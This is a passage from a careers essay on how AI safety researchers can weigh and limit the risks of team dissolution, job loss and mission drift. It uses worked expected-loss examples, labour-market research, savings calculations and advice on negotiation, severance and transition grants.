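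Ranking labs against nonprofits is much harder, partly because nonprofits tend to lose jobs at the same time. If a major donor fails once in ten years and a fifth of nonprofit jobs disappear, the average loss is 2% a year, but nine of those ten years will look safe.

Kinds of employer can't be reliably ranked by how often they dissolve teams, because nonprofits and universities rarely announce when a small team closes. A nonprofit with five staff may also be a single team, so its closure would count as both job loss and team dissolution.

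Mission drift is best documented at government institutes, partly because governments publish the institutes' remits. Anyone can compare the US institute's 2024 and 2025 goals, but a lab can change a team's priorities privately. The UK institute's work has changed much less than the US institute's, so even a fair ranking of employer types would hide a large difference between the two governments.

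### What data would allow a ranking

A researcher could list every safety team and organisation that existed on a given date, then check each year which ones remained. McAleese's 2025 lists would be a good starting point because he compiled them before anyone knew which organisations would close. For each one that closed, the researcher would also need to find out how many members lost their jobs, moved to other teams, or resigned within a year.

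Mission drift would be harder to record, because someone has to judge whether an employer's purpose has changed. Researchers could survey the same employees every year about what share of their time goes on the work they were hired to do. They would have to follow people after they left, since those who resigned over a change may have noticed it most.

Finding out which kind of employer is least stable would take a lot of data. Suppose teams at one kind of employer have a hazard rate of 0.1 a year and teams at another have 0.2. A study would need about 230 team-years from each kind, such as 46 teams followed for five years, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. There may be enough nonprofits for such a study, and possibly enough university groups. There are far too few government AI safety institutes, so for many years their staff will have to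 rely on their judgement of particular institutes.

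## How should instability enter a career decision?

A job-seeker can estimate how much safety work and pay they could lose to instability in each job, then weigh those losses against the job's value. With plausible numbers, the losses often come to less than a tenth of a year's work, too little to outweigh the advantages of a clearly better job. They can be much larger if the job is likely to drift from its purpose, or if the person could not afford a long job search.

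### Two offers compared

The first step is to multiply the chance of each kind of failure in a year by the time it would take to get back to suitable work. The result is an expected loss, which is an average over many people in the same position, most of whom lose nothing in any one year while a few lose a lot.

Suppose Nadia, a safety researcher, has two offers. Offer A is from a frontier lab, where she thinks her team has a 30% chance of ending each year. If it ends, half the members would go straight to other safety work, and the other half would spend four months on product work first. Offer B is from a nonprofit, where she has a 15% chance of losing her job each year and would need six months to find another.

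- Offer A costs 0.30 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.6 months of safety work a year.
- Offer B costs 0.15 × 6 = 0.9 months a year.

Offer A is twice as likely to go wrong, but its expected loss of safety work is smaller. The ranking reverses if returning from product work takes more than six months, because at six months Offer A's expected loss is 0.30 × 0.5 × 6 = 0.9 months, the same as the other offer's.

Lost pay is a separate calculation. The lab keeps paying Nadia after her team ends, so she loses no pay with Offer A. With Offer B she loses 0.9 months' pay a year, minus any severance or unemployment benefit.

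These inputs are guesses, so she should try others. The rough hazard rates for lab teams gave yearly chances of 13% to 46%, depending on which teams were counted. At 13%, the loss from Offer A is about 0.3 months, and at 46% it is 0.9 months, the same as for Offer B.

Nadia also has to consider how much good the work does. Offer A leaves her 11.4 months of safety work a year and Offer B leaves 11.1, so Offer B is better if a month there does 3% more good. Hardly anyone can estimate the value of research that precisely, so a gap of 0.3 months should only settle a choice between jobs that otherwise look equally good.

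Skills and reputation affect the calculation mainly by changing how long the next job search takes. If the nonprofit gave Nadia publications and contacts that cut her search to three months, she would lose 0.45 months a year with Offer B, making it better than Offer A.

Lab experience usually helps in finding the next job. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, a forum post by someone about to join a lab's safety team, says former lab staff generally have strong prospects. It also warns that an AI disaster could damage the reputation of labs and the people who worked there. 80,000 Hours adds that governments and independent evaluators may doubt a former lab employee's independence, especially if she still owns shares. Collin Burns's removal from the US institute suggests that people can lose a position because of a past employer even after they have been appointed. A lab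 job might therefore shorten Nadia's search with some employers and lengthen it with others, so she should estimate her search time for the particular employers she would want next.

### Adding mission drift

Mission drift can take away more safety work than either of these events because it can last so long. Suppose Offer A also has a 20% chance each year of moving half of Nadia's time to product work. She would take 18 months to notice, decide to leave and start a new job. That adds an expected loss of 0.20 × 0.5 × 18 = 1.8 months of safety work a year, twice the total expected loss from Offer B.

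| Expected loss per year | Offer A | Offer B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety work, from team dissolution | 0.6 months | None |
| Safety work, from job loss | None | 0.9 months |
| Safety work, from mission drift | 1.8 months | None |
| Total safety work | 2.4 months | 0.9 months |
| Pay | None | 0.9 months |

The table assumes that the nonprofit's purpose is stable. If both jobs were equally likely to drift, the drift would cancel out and Offer A would be ahead again. Nadia also shouldn't count a change as drift if it is only a better way to reach the same goal.

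The result depends heavily on how long she would stay after the change. If she left within three months, she would lose 0.3 months a year to drift, and the two offers would tie at 0.9. She has more control over when she leaves than over the lab's priorities.

### When several employers are in trouble at once

So far Nadia has been looking for work in a normal market. If AI companies fall in value, she could lose the job and also have a harder time finding the next one.

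The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, warned that the financing of AI is "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and that this makes trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to another. The largest technology companies now have more than $4 trillion in debts and off-balance-sheet commitments, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Companies in the Nasdaq composite index had just lost more than $4 trillion in market value in one week, though prices then partly recovered.

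A deep fall would affect the main employers in different ways. Labs would find it harder to raise money and might cut staff. Donors who hold lab shares would have less to give. Governments would collect less tax, and the Bank of England says that rising public debt has already left them less able to respond to shocks. Universities depend on some of the same donors, companies and public budgets.

Donations could shrink quickly if Anthropic's share price falls. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports an estimate that charitable commitments by Anthropic and its employees were worth $156 billion on the company's first day of trading. Four days later, the same shares were worth about $144 billion. The founders' separate pledges to give away 80% of their shares are not legally binding. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many employees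 cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027 and that nonprofits are not counting on an immediate windfall.

Only part of this money would go to AI safety, but the field's growth plans depend on it. *AI safety philanthropic capital* forecasts future funding from just two main sources: the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI and the wealth of Anthropic's founders. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that a fall in AI shares would cut the budget for outside scrutiny of labs just as the need for it grew.

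A shock like this changes Nadia's calculation for Offer B. Suppose 10 of the 15 percentage points of her yearly risk of losing the job come from ordinary causes, after which she would need six months to find another. The other five come from a market crash, after which she would need 12 months because many other people would be looking too. The expected loss is then 0.10 × 6 + 0.05 × 12 = 1.2 months a year instead of 0.9. The crash accounts for a third of the risk of losing her job but half of the expected time out of work.

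Moving from a lab to a nonprofit would protect Nadia from reorganisations at the lab, but much less from a crash if the nonprofit's donors hold lab shares. A permanent government post is safer once she has it, but a hiring freeze could stop her from getting one after a crash has begun.

This danger can be exaggerated. The Bank found that recent market falls had spread little, and it did not predict a crash. Grantees would also be better off than they were after FTX, because the estate of a bankrupt fraud would not be trying to recover their grants. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports the view that nobody could claw back gifts of legitimately earned Anthropic shares, even if the whole industry collapsed. If shares fell because AI progress had slowed, researchers would have more time to solve the problem, so a lost month would matter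 less. That would not be true if high interest rates caused the fall and the models kept improving.

### Does high demand make job loss cheap?

Someone who loses a job in AI safety may not find another soon, even though many organisations in the field struggle to hire. Research on other workers shows that losing a job can greatly reduce earnings. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, Davis and von Wachter (2011) followed US workers for up to 20 years after mass layoffs. Men lost the equivalent of 1.4 years' earnings if unemployment was below 6% at the time, and 2.8 years' if it was above 8%.

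Graduates who lost a job through no fault of their own earned 36% less ten years later than graduates who had not, according to the Chicago Fed's *The High and Lasting Costs of Job Displacement* (2024). The gap was 18% for people without a degree, although graduates were less likely to lose their jobs.

Individual outcomes vary widely around these averages. Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the consequences of job displacement*, studied everyone who lost a job when West German firms closed between 2000 and 2005. The most common loss was three months' pay over five years, and about a quarter of workers came out ahead. A minority with catastrophic losses made the average loss larger.

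Time out of work seems to explain much of the difference. *Job Displacement and Earnings Losses* (Fallick, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2024) used US payroll records to follow people who left firms that were shrinking by at least 30%. People who started a new job in the same quarter lost no earnings on average, while those who were out of work for a year or more were still earning over $3,000 less per quarter six years later. Even one full quarter without work was associated with a lasting loss. The pattern held among people who had left the same firm, so a weak local economy is unlikely to be the whole explanation. However, those who found work quickly may have had better contacts or been stronger candidates.

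High demand therefore protects Nadia only if it would get her a job quickly. It probably would for an experienced technical researcher. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about the software industry, describes the 2026 market as "incredible" for people in AI engineering and machine learning, and tough for most others. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what is known about hiring in the field, finds that senior researchers and research managers are especially scarce.

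Junior researchers face much more competition. The same review expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish AI safety fellowships in 2026, in a field that may employ only a few thousand. Employers have few senior people to supervise new recruits, so they look for people who can already work independently. Openings for operations staff and other generalists often attract hundreds of applicants, yet employers say almost none are suitable and can struggle to fill the post.

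Hiring has also slowed in the wider job market. Recruiters now handle about 291 applications per hire, up from roughly 100 in early 2021, according to Axios (2026), and an opening takes almost 25% longer to fill than before the pandemic. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026) covers people who, since January 2023, had lost a job they had held for at least three years. By January 2026, 77% of those from the information sector were working again, compared with 66% across all sectors. Among people in all sectors who had lost a full-time job and found another, 49% earned at least as much as before, down from 62% two years earlier.

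Nadia should therefore allow for lower pay after the search as well as no pay during it. People who had spent less time with their employer still earned 9% to 12% less in the long term after losing a job, according to the Scholars Strategy Network's *The Human Downsides of Job Loss in Good Times and Bad*. A 10% pay cut for five years equals six months' pay. Adding that to a six-month search doubles the expected cost of Offer B from 0.9 to 1.8 months' pay a year. An experienced researcher in a strong market could reasonably leave out this extra loss.

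High demand for AI skills may also do more to protect Nadia's pay than to keep her in safety work. The German workers who recovered best changed occupation, industry or region straight away. Nadia could do the same by taking a machine-learning job at a bank within a month. She would lose very little money, but she might not return to safety research for years.

### Do short timelines make security less important?

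Some researchers expect AI to outperform people at most intellectual work within a few years, and conclude that long-term job security hardly matters. They are right about some kinds of security. For example, a tenured post that a researcher could not reach until 2040 is worth little to her if she thinks the most important research has to happen by 2030.

Interruptions matter more if timelines are short, however. A six-month job search takes up 17% of a three-year period but less than 2% of a 30-year career. If Nadia thinks the next three years matter most, she should worry less about how long a contract lasts and more about how quickly she could get back to work. She might also prefer a lab, since *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* argues that research done elsewhere may take too long to influence the models that matter.

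Short timelines don't justify running down Nadia's savings either. The same post suggests that money could be more valuable than usual if AI is about to make human intellectual work obsolete, because people might not get another chance to earn it. Nadia could also be wrong about the date. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will transform the economy by 2030, then by her own estimate she has a 50% chance of still needing an ordinary income after that.

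### Dependants, savings and visas

Two people with the same chance of losing a job can face very different risks. If both have $30,000 in savings, a single researcher who spends $3,000 a month can search for ten months, while a parent who spends $10,000 a month has to find work within three months.

Searches also vary in length, so planning for the average is not enough. Suppose Nadia's search after losing Offer B would take six months on average, and her chance of finding a job is the same every month. The search would then have a 72% chance (e^(−2/6)) of outlasting two months of savings and a 14% chance (e^(−12/6)) of outlasting 12 months of savings.

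Now suppose that when the money runs out she has to take the first job she can get, outside AI safety, and stays away for two years. The table includes the search and those two years.

| If Nadia takes Offer B | Two months of savings | Twelve months of savings |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a search outlasts her savings | 72% | 14% |
| Chance of this happening in a given year | 11% | 2% |
| Expected safety work lost per year | 2.8 months | 1.3 months |

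Counting drift, Nadia would lose 2.4 months of safety work a year under Offer A. She would lose less at the nonprofit if she had a year's savings, but less at the lab if she had only two months' savings. Work at the lab is more likely to drift, but the lab would keep paying her while she looked for a way back to safety work.

People with dependants or little in savings therefore have good reason to give job loss more weight than team dissolution or drift, even if they care only about the research. This does not always mean choosing the employer with the lowest risk of job loss. A lab salary might let Nadia save a year's expenses in her first year, and then she could afford a riskier job.

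A work visa can impose a deadline that savings cannot extend. People on an H-1B, a common US visa for skilled workers, usually have up to 60 days after their job ends to find a new sponsor, change their immigration status or leave the country. On the same assumptions, Nadia would have a 72% chance of missing that deadline.

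## What can a person do to limit the damage?

A person can ask about an employer's money and management before accepting a job, save enough for a long job search, and keep producing work that other employers can judge. Most of this advice is plausible but unproven. The case for saving draws on research about workers outside AI safety, and most of the rest comes from careers advisers and people in the field. Nobody seems to have tested whether AI safety workers who follow this advice recover faster from losing a job.

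### Before accepting a job

Candidates usually have the most bargaining power between receiving an offer and accepting it. Asking questions at that stage takes a few hours and is perhaps a little awkward. The table gives a question for each kind of employer and an invented answer that should worry a candidate.

| Employer | Question | A worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab | Whom does the team's manager report to, and what happened to earlier teams that did this work? | "We reorganise a lot, so don't think too much about which team you're on." |
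| Nonprofit | How long would your reserves last if your largest funder stopped giving? | "They've always renewed." |
| University | Which grant pays for this post, and when does it end? | "We have the first year's money and expect to find the rest." |
| Government | Is the post permanent, and what would happen to me if the institute closed? | "It's a fixed term, but we nearly always extend." |

Advice for people joining start-ups applies well to nonprofits. Y Combinator's *How to pick the right startup to work for* recommends asking about runway, spending and plans for future funding. Built In's *8 Interview Questions to Ask to Avoid Joining a Doomed Tech Startup* adds a question about how many customers provide the revenue. For a nonprofit, the equivalent question is what share of its income comes from its largest funder.

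A candidate should also ask what a runway figure includes. Suppose a director says the charity has 18 months of runway, but it has $900,000 in the bank and spends $100,000 a month. That money will last nine months, and the other nine may depend on a grant the charity has applied for but not won. Rapid hiring doesn't show that funding is secure, and Go Further Together's *Foolproof nonprofit job search* lists expansion without secured funding as a warning sign.

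How much runway is enough depends on the candidate. For *On Meeting the Legitimate Needs of Mid-Career Talent*, mxschons interviewed senior people in AI assurance and concluded that people with families and mortgages reasonably expect two years of funding, while six months can suit someone just starting out. But one-year grants are common, so a two-year rule would exclude many small nonprofits. A commenter on the forum post *Things to check about a job or internship* argues that a talented person may do the most good at an overlooked organisation, though probably with less security.

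The same post suggests speaking to people who have left the employer, including some it did not offer as references. At a lab, former members of the team may know more about past reorganisations than the recruiter does. Candidates can also watch for changes to the job during the application, as 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging people who applied for jobs reducing catastrophic risks to try out for other roles.

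Notice and severance are worth negotiating at this stage, because most US employers have no legal duty to pay severance. The employer may offer a lower salary in return. For someone on an H-1B visa, two months' notice on the payroll is usually better than the same money as a lump sum, because the 60-day limit normally starts after the last day of paid employment.

If an employer makes any of these promises in conversation, the candidate can send a short message afterwards listing what was agreed and asking whether the list is right. This can prevent a later argument about what the manager said, though it won't bind a funder or a minister.

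### How much to save

Grace, a hypothetical research manager at a US nonprofit, has saved $30,000, enough to cover six months at her current spending of $5,000 a month. If she lost her job, she could cut her spending by $1,000 a month but would have to pay about $700 a month for health insurance. She would then spend about $4,700 a month, so her savings would last about 6.4 months.

If Grace's search follows the same pattern as Nadia's, averaging six months, it has a 34% chance of outlasting her savings. To reduce that to 10%, she would need about 14 months' expenses, or $65,000. Saving the other $35,000 at $1,500 a month would take her almost two years.

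Published advice on how much to save varies widely. 80,000 Hours' *Why even our readers should save enough to live for 6-24 months* (2015) recommends at least 6 to 12 months of living expenses for most people it advises, and up to 24 for flexibility. *Earning to save*, a forum post, argues for 12 to 36 months. The table shows how likely a job search is to outlast each amount, on the same assumptions.

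| Savings | Average search of 6 months | Average search of 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 37% | 61% |
| 12 months | 14% | 37% |
| 24 months | 2% | 14% |
| 36 months | Under 1% | 5% |

A third year of savings adds very little protection in a normal market, but more in a crash that doubles the length of the average job search. *Having a savings target seems important* argues that the usual six-month emergency fund may not suit people who expect AI to cause large shocks. Savings can also pay for retraining or starting an organisation, which is the main reason 80,000 Hours gives for saving more than a basic reserve.

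Research on displaced workers supports keeping a reserve, but it also links a quick return to work with smaller losses. With two years' savings, Grace might search less urgently. The money would help her most by letting her turn down jobs outside AI safety, so she should still start applying at once.

Lab employees may have much of their wealth in their employer's shares, which could fall in value just as the lab cuts jobs. They may also get used to spending a lab salary. Mxschons estimates that moving from a highly paid post at a large organisation to a lower-paid one at a small organisation can halve basic salary, before counting lost shares and bonuses. A lab researcher who might want to work for a nonprofit should therefore try to keep rent and other fixed costs low enough to afford on half pay.

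80,000 Hours also considered a shared insurance fund. If four people each had a one-in-four chance of losing their job, they could each pay $5,000 a year into the fund instead of each saving $20,000. 80,000 Hours worried mainly about how to decide who deserved a payment. In AI safety, a market crash could also put all four people out of work in the same year, when the fund could pay only one of them.

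### Skills, evidence and contacts

A safety researcher needs to have produced work that a stranger can assess, because employers in this field can be choosy. *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market*, an older account, says that safety employers can often hire people who contribute almost immediately, while employers in other industries expect to train recruits for months. Some funders want evidence too. BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* asks applicants for links to their strongest relevant work, but those without any can offer comparable evidence.

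This is difficult for people who do confidential work. A lab researcher could agree with her manager to publish one paper or software tool a year, even if it covers only a small part of her work. A manager who cannot publish can record facts that a future employer will understand, such as the size of their budget or how many people they supervised. This may take several weeks a year that could have gone into more urgent research.

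Contacts in a second sector help when the first is in trouble. Jasmine Wang, for example, was an intern at OpenAI in 2019, led a team at the UK institute, and returned to OpenAI in 2025, according to Korbak and colleagues. Someone with that history can ask former colleagues in government about jobs if the labs stop hiring. Friends outside the company also make it easier to notice if it drifts from its mission. 80,000 Hours warns against talking only to people whose incomes depend on the company's success.

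An anonymous forum user suggested in *nananana nananana heyhey anon's shortform* that people building careers around effective altruism, a movement closely linked to AI safety, test their dependence on it by asking what would happen to them if it no longer existed in ten years. Having a less impressive CV than they might have had is acceptable, but having no skills that anyone else would pay for is a reason to change plans.

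### Permission to share work

Safety researchers who work with outsiders should get written approval each time they share something sensitive. In the request, they should name the recipient, the reason for sending the document and its exact version, so that nobody can later confuse that version with another draft. They should keep the reply in the employer's own system, because forwarding it to a personal account could itself break the rules.

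Waiting for approval may delay a project by a day or more, and approval offers only limited protection. Mikita Balesni says he had checked with his managers before OpenAI dismissed him. An employer can also change its rules, or decide the manager had no authority to approve the disclosure. But a clear record of the approval would support the researcher's account better than a disputed memory of a conversation.

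Rules about sharing work with outsiders can differ between teams at the same company. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* reports that Anthropic's interpretability team generally did not work with outsiders, while its alignment science team worked with them more freely. Anyone who changes teams should ask again what they may share.

### Deciding in advance when to leave

People who fear getting used to a worse job can write down the conditions under which they would leave. An Anthropic employee did this before joining, with "hard" lines that depend on a particular event and "soft" ones that depend on judgement. The employee also resolved not to count pay or pledged donations as reasons to stay.

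Events at Google in 2026 show why a condition should be specific. Google signed a military AI deal with no restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and the safety researcher Alex Turner resigned because he could not stay "in good conscience" (Turner, *Why I left Google DeepMind*). Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, had pledged in 2018 never to support the development or use of autonomous weapons. He stayed for about three months after the deal, then left to start a company. Nothing public shows that he left because of the deal, so it is hard to tell whether his pledge affected his decision.

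A more useful condition specifies an event, a date and an action. Grace might write: "If I spend less than two days a week on safety research for three months, I will ask my manager to restore the time. If nothing has changed three months later, I will start applying elsewhere." This condition is easy to check, but it may be too rigid, since she could learn something that makes the new work worth doing.

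If an employee published the conditions under which she would resign, others could hold her to them, but the practice might encourage empty statements. In Lovkush's *When would you leave Anthropic*, a researcher at the company predicts that colleagues would copy and paste a standard text. The two also discussed having a private conversation every six months with someone outside the company. This takes an hour or two and leaves the employee free to change her mind, but the other person cannot make her resign.

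A written condition will have little force if the person can't afford to leave. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic over his concerns about AI two months before his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he would try to keep his lifestyle and financial commitments at a level he could comfortably sustain if he left or the shares lost value. A reader replied that someone evaluating an AI model should not own shares in its developer. Refusing shares would remove the conflict of interest more completely, but few employees are likely to give up such a large part of their pay.

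### The first weeks after losing a job

A person who has just lost a job should not sign a severance agreement on the same day. These agreements usually offer money in return for giving up legal claims, and they may forbid criticism of the employer. In the US, workers aged 40 or over must normally be given at least 21 days to consider an agreement that waives age-discrimination claims, and seven days after signing to change their minds. In the UK, employees must take independent advice before a settlement agreement can waive most employment claims, and employers often contribute to the cost of that advice.

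An employment lawyer may charge several hundred pounds or dollars, or much more in a dispute. The fee is worth paying if the agreement involves shares, a restriction on future work or a possible whistleblowing claim. The lawyer can also ask for a later end date, an agreed reference and a list of projects the person may describe in interviews. People with share options should check the deadline for buying the shares, which is often about three months after leaving the job.

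Two funders offer grants that could help someone stay in the field while looking for work.

| | BlueDot | Coefficient Giving |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $20,000 to $200,000 | No published limits |
| Time to a decision | About two weeks | Usually within six weeks |
| Graduate study | Generally no | Yes |
| If the person finds a job | Returns the unused money | Reports the income; the grant may change |

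BlueDot has awarded $5.3 million in 84 grants, an average of about $63,000. A grant of that size would cover Grace's reduced expenses for 13 months before any tax. She would have to work full-time on an agreed plan and send weekly updates, leaving her less time for job applications. BlueDot also cannot send money to some countries, including India and China.

Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* can support independent study, unpaid internships and time spent exploring careers. One recipient, Bryce Cai, estimated that his move into AI safety would have taken several months longer without the grant. The funder chose which stories to publish, so his experience does not show how much a typical grant helps.

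These grants are linked because Coefficient Giving is also a large funder of BlueDot, and the two jointly evaluated some applications for several weeks in 2026. If Coefficient Giving cut its budget, researchers could lose their jobs and their best sources of emergency funding at the same time.

Fellowships are harder to use after an unexpected job loss because they start on fixed dates. OpenAI's runs from September 2026 to February 2027, but applications closed on 3 May, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*. A researcher who lost her job in June would have missed it. Anthropic's programme had cohorts starting in May and July 2026. More than 40% of its first cohort later joined the company full-time, according to *Anthropic Fellows Program for AI safety research*, but Anthropic chose those fellows from a pool of applicants,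 so the figure may not hold for others.

### What happened to people whose teams ended

The best-documented moves are those of people who were already well known.

| Person | Team that ended | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Superalignment | Joined Anthropic the same month |
| Miles Brundage | AGI Readiness | Co-founded a nonprofit, which launched 15 months after he left |
| Joshua Achiam | Mission Alignment | Took another post at OpenAI, then announced his departure five months later |
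| Abram Demski | MIRI's agent foundations team | Continued independently; still had no funding over a month later |

Brundage's new nonprofit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), works on outside audits of AI companies. He already knew people in several sectors because he had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and a US Department of Energy agency before OpenAI, according to IFP's *Miles Brundage*. Even so, his new job depends on temporary funding. Kahn (2026), *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work. At the planned rate of spending, the $7.5 million would last about 14 months.

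Much less is public about the rest of Brundage's team at OpenAI. He did not say where the other staff would go, according to Fortune (2024). Rosie Campbell, a close colleague, resigned soon afterwards and said his departure had influenced her decision (Futurism, *I’ve been unsettled by some of the shifts over the last year*). Those who left the field or found new work without publicity are missing from the record.

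Famous researchers are a poor guide to how quickly others will find another job. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) describes labs competing for people such as John Jumper, a Nobel laureate who left Google DeepMind for Anthropic. *From comfort zone to frontiers of impact* describes its writer's harder search. He reviewed nearly 120 opportunities and sent 24 job applications in 2024, but did not find his post at MATS, a research training programme, until 2025. He was changing careers, so an experienced safety researcher might need less time. Liu (2026), in *job diary*, was about to finish a doctorate and still called finding an alignment job "super challenging".

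### When the advice conflicts

Keeping many options open can leave a researcher without deep skill in any one area. Suppose she spends one year on interpretability, one on policy and one on cybersecurity. She has contacts in all three areas, but an employer who needs someone to contribute immediately may prefer a candidate with three years in one of them.

The opposite risk is expertise that only one or two employers want, as some of MIRI's mathematicians discovered. A reasonable compromise is to learn thoroughly one method that several kinds of employer use. For example, labs, government institutes and nonprofits all need people who can design reliable tests of AI models. This advice would be wrong for someone whose best chance of an important discovery is in an unpopular subject. She may do better to accept the insecurity and save more money.

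A published paper or public software tool lets employers judge a researcher without relying on her former manager. Public criticism of a company may help her find a job with its critics but make other labs less willing to hire her. Funders can react badly too. The Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant over a researcher's public statements.

People cannot always control how visible they become. Korbak and colleagues wrote that they had not told the media about their dismissals and "would much rather not have been unexpectedly thrown into the spotlight". Coxon chose to announce his resignation, but he could hardly have expected more than 115 million views. Someone who wants to be visible to employers can usually start with technical work, which carries less risk than a public dispute. If she later decides she must criticise her employer, it would be safer to get legal advice and build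 up savings before posting anything.
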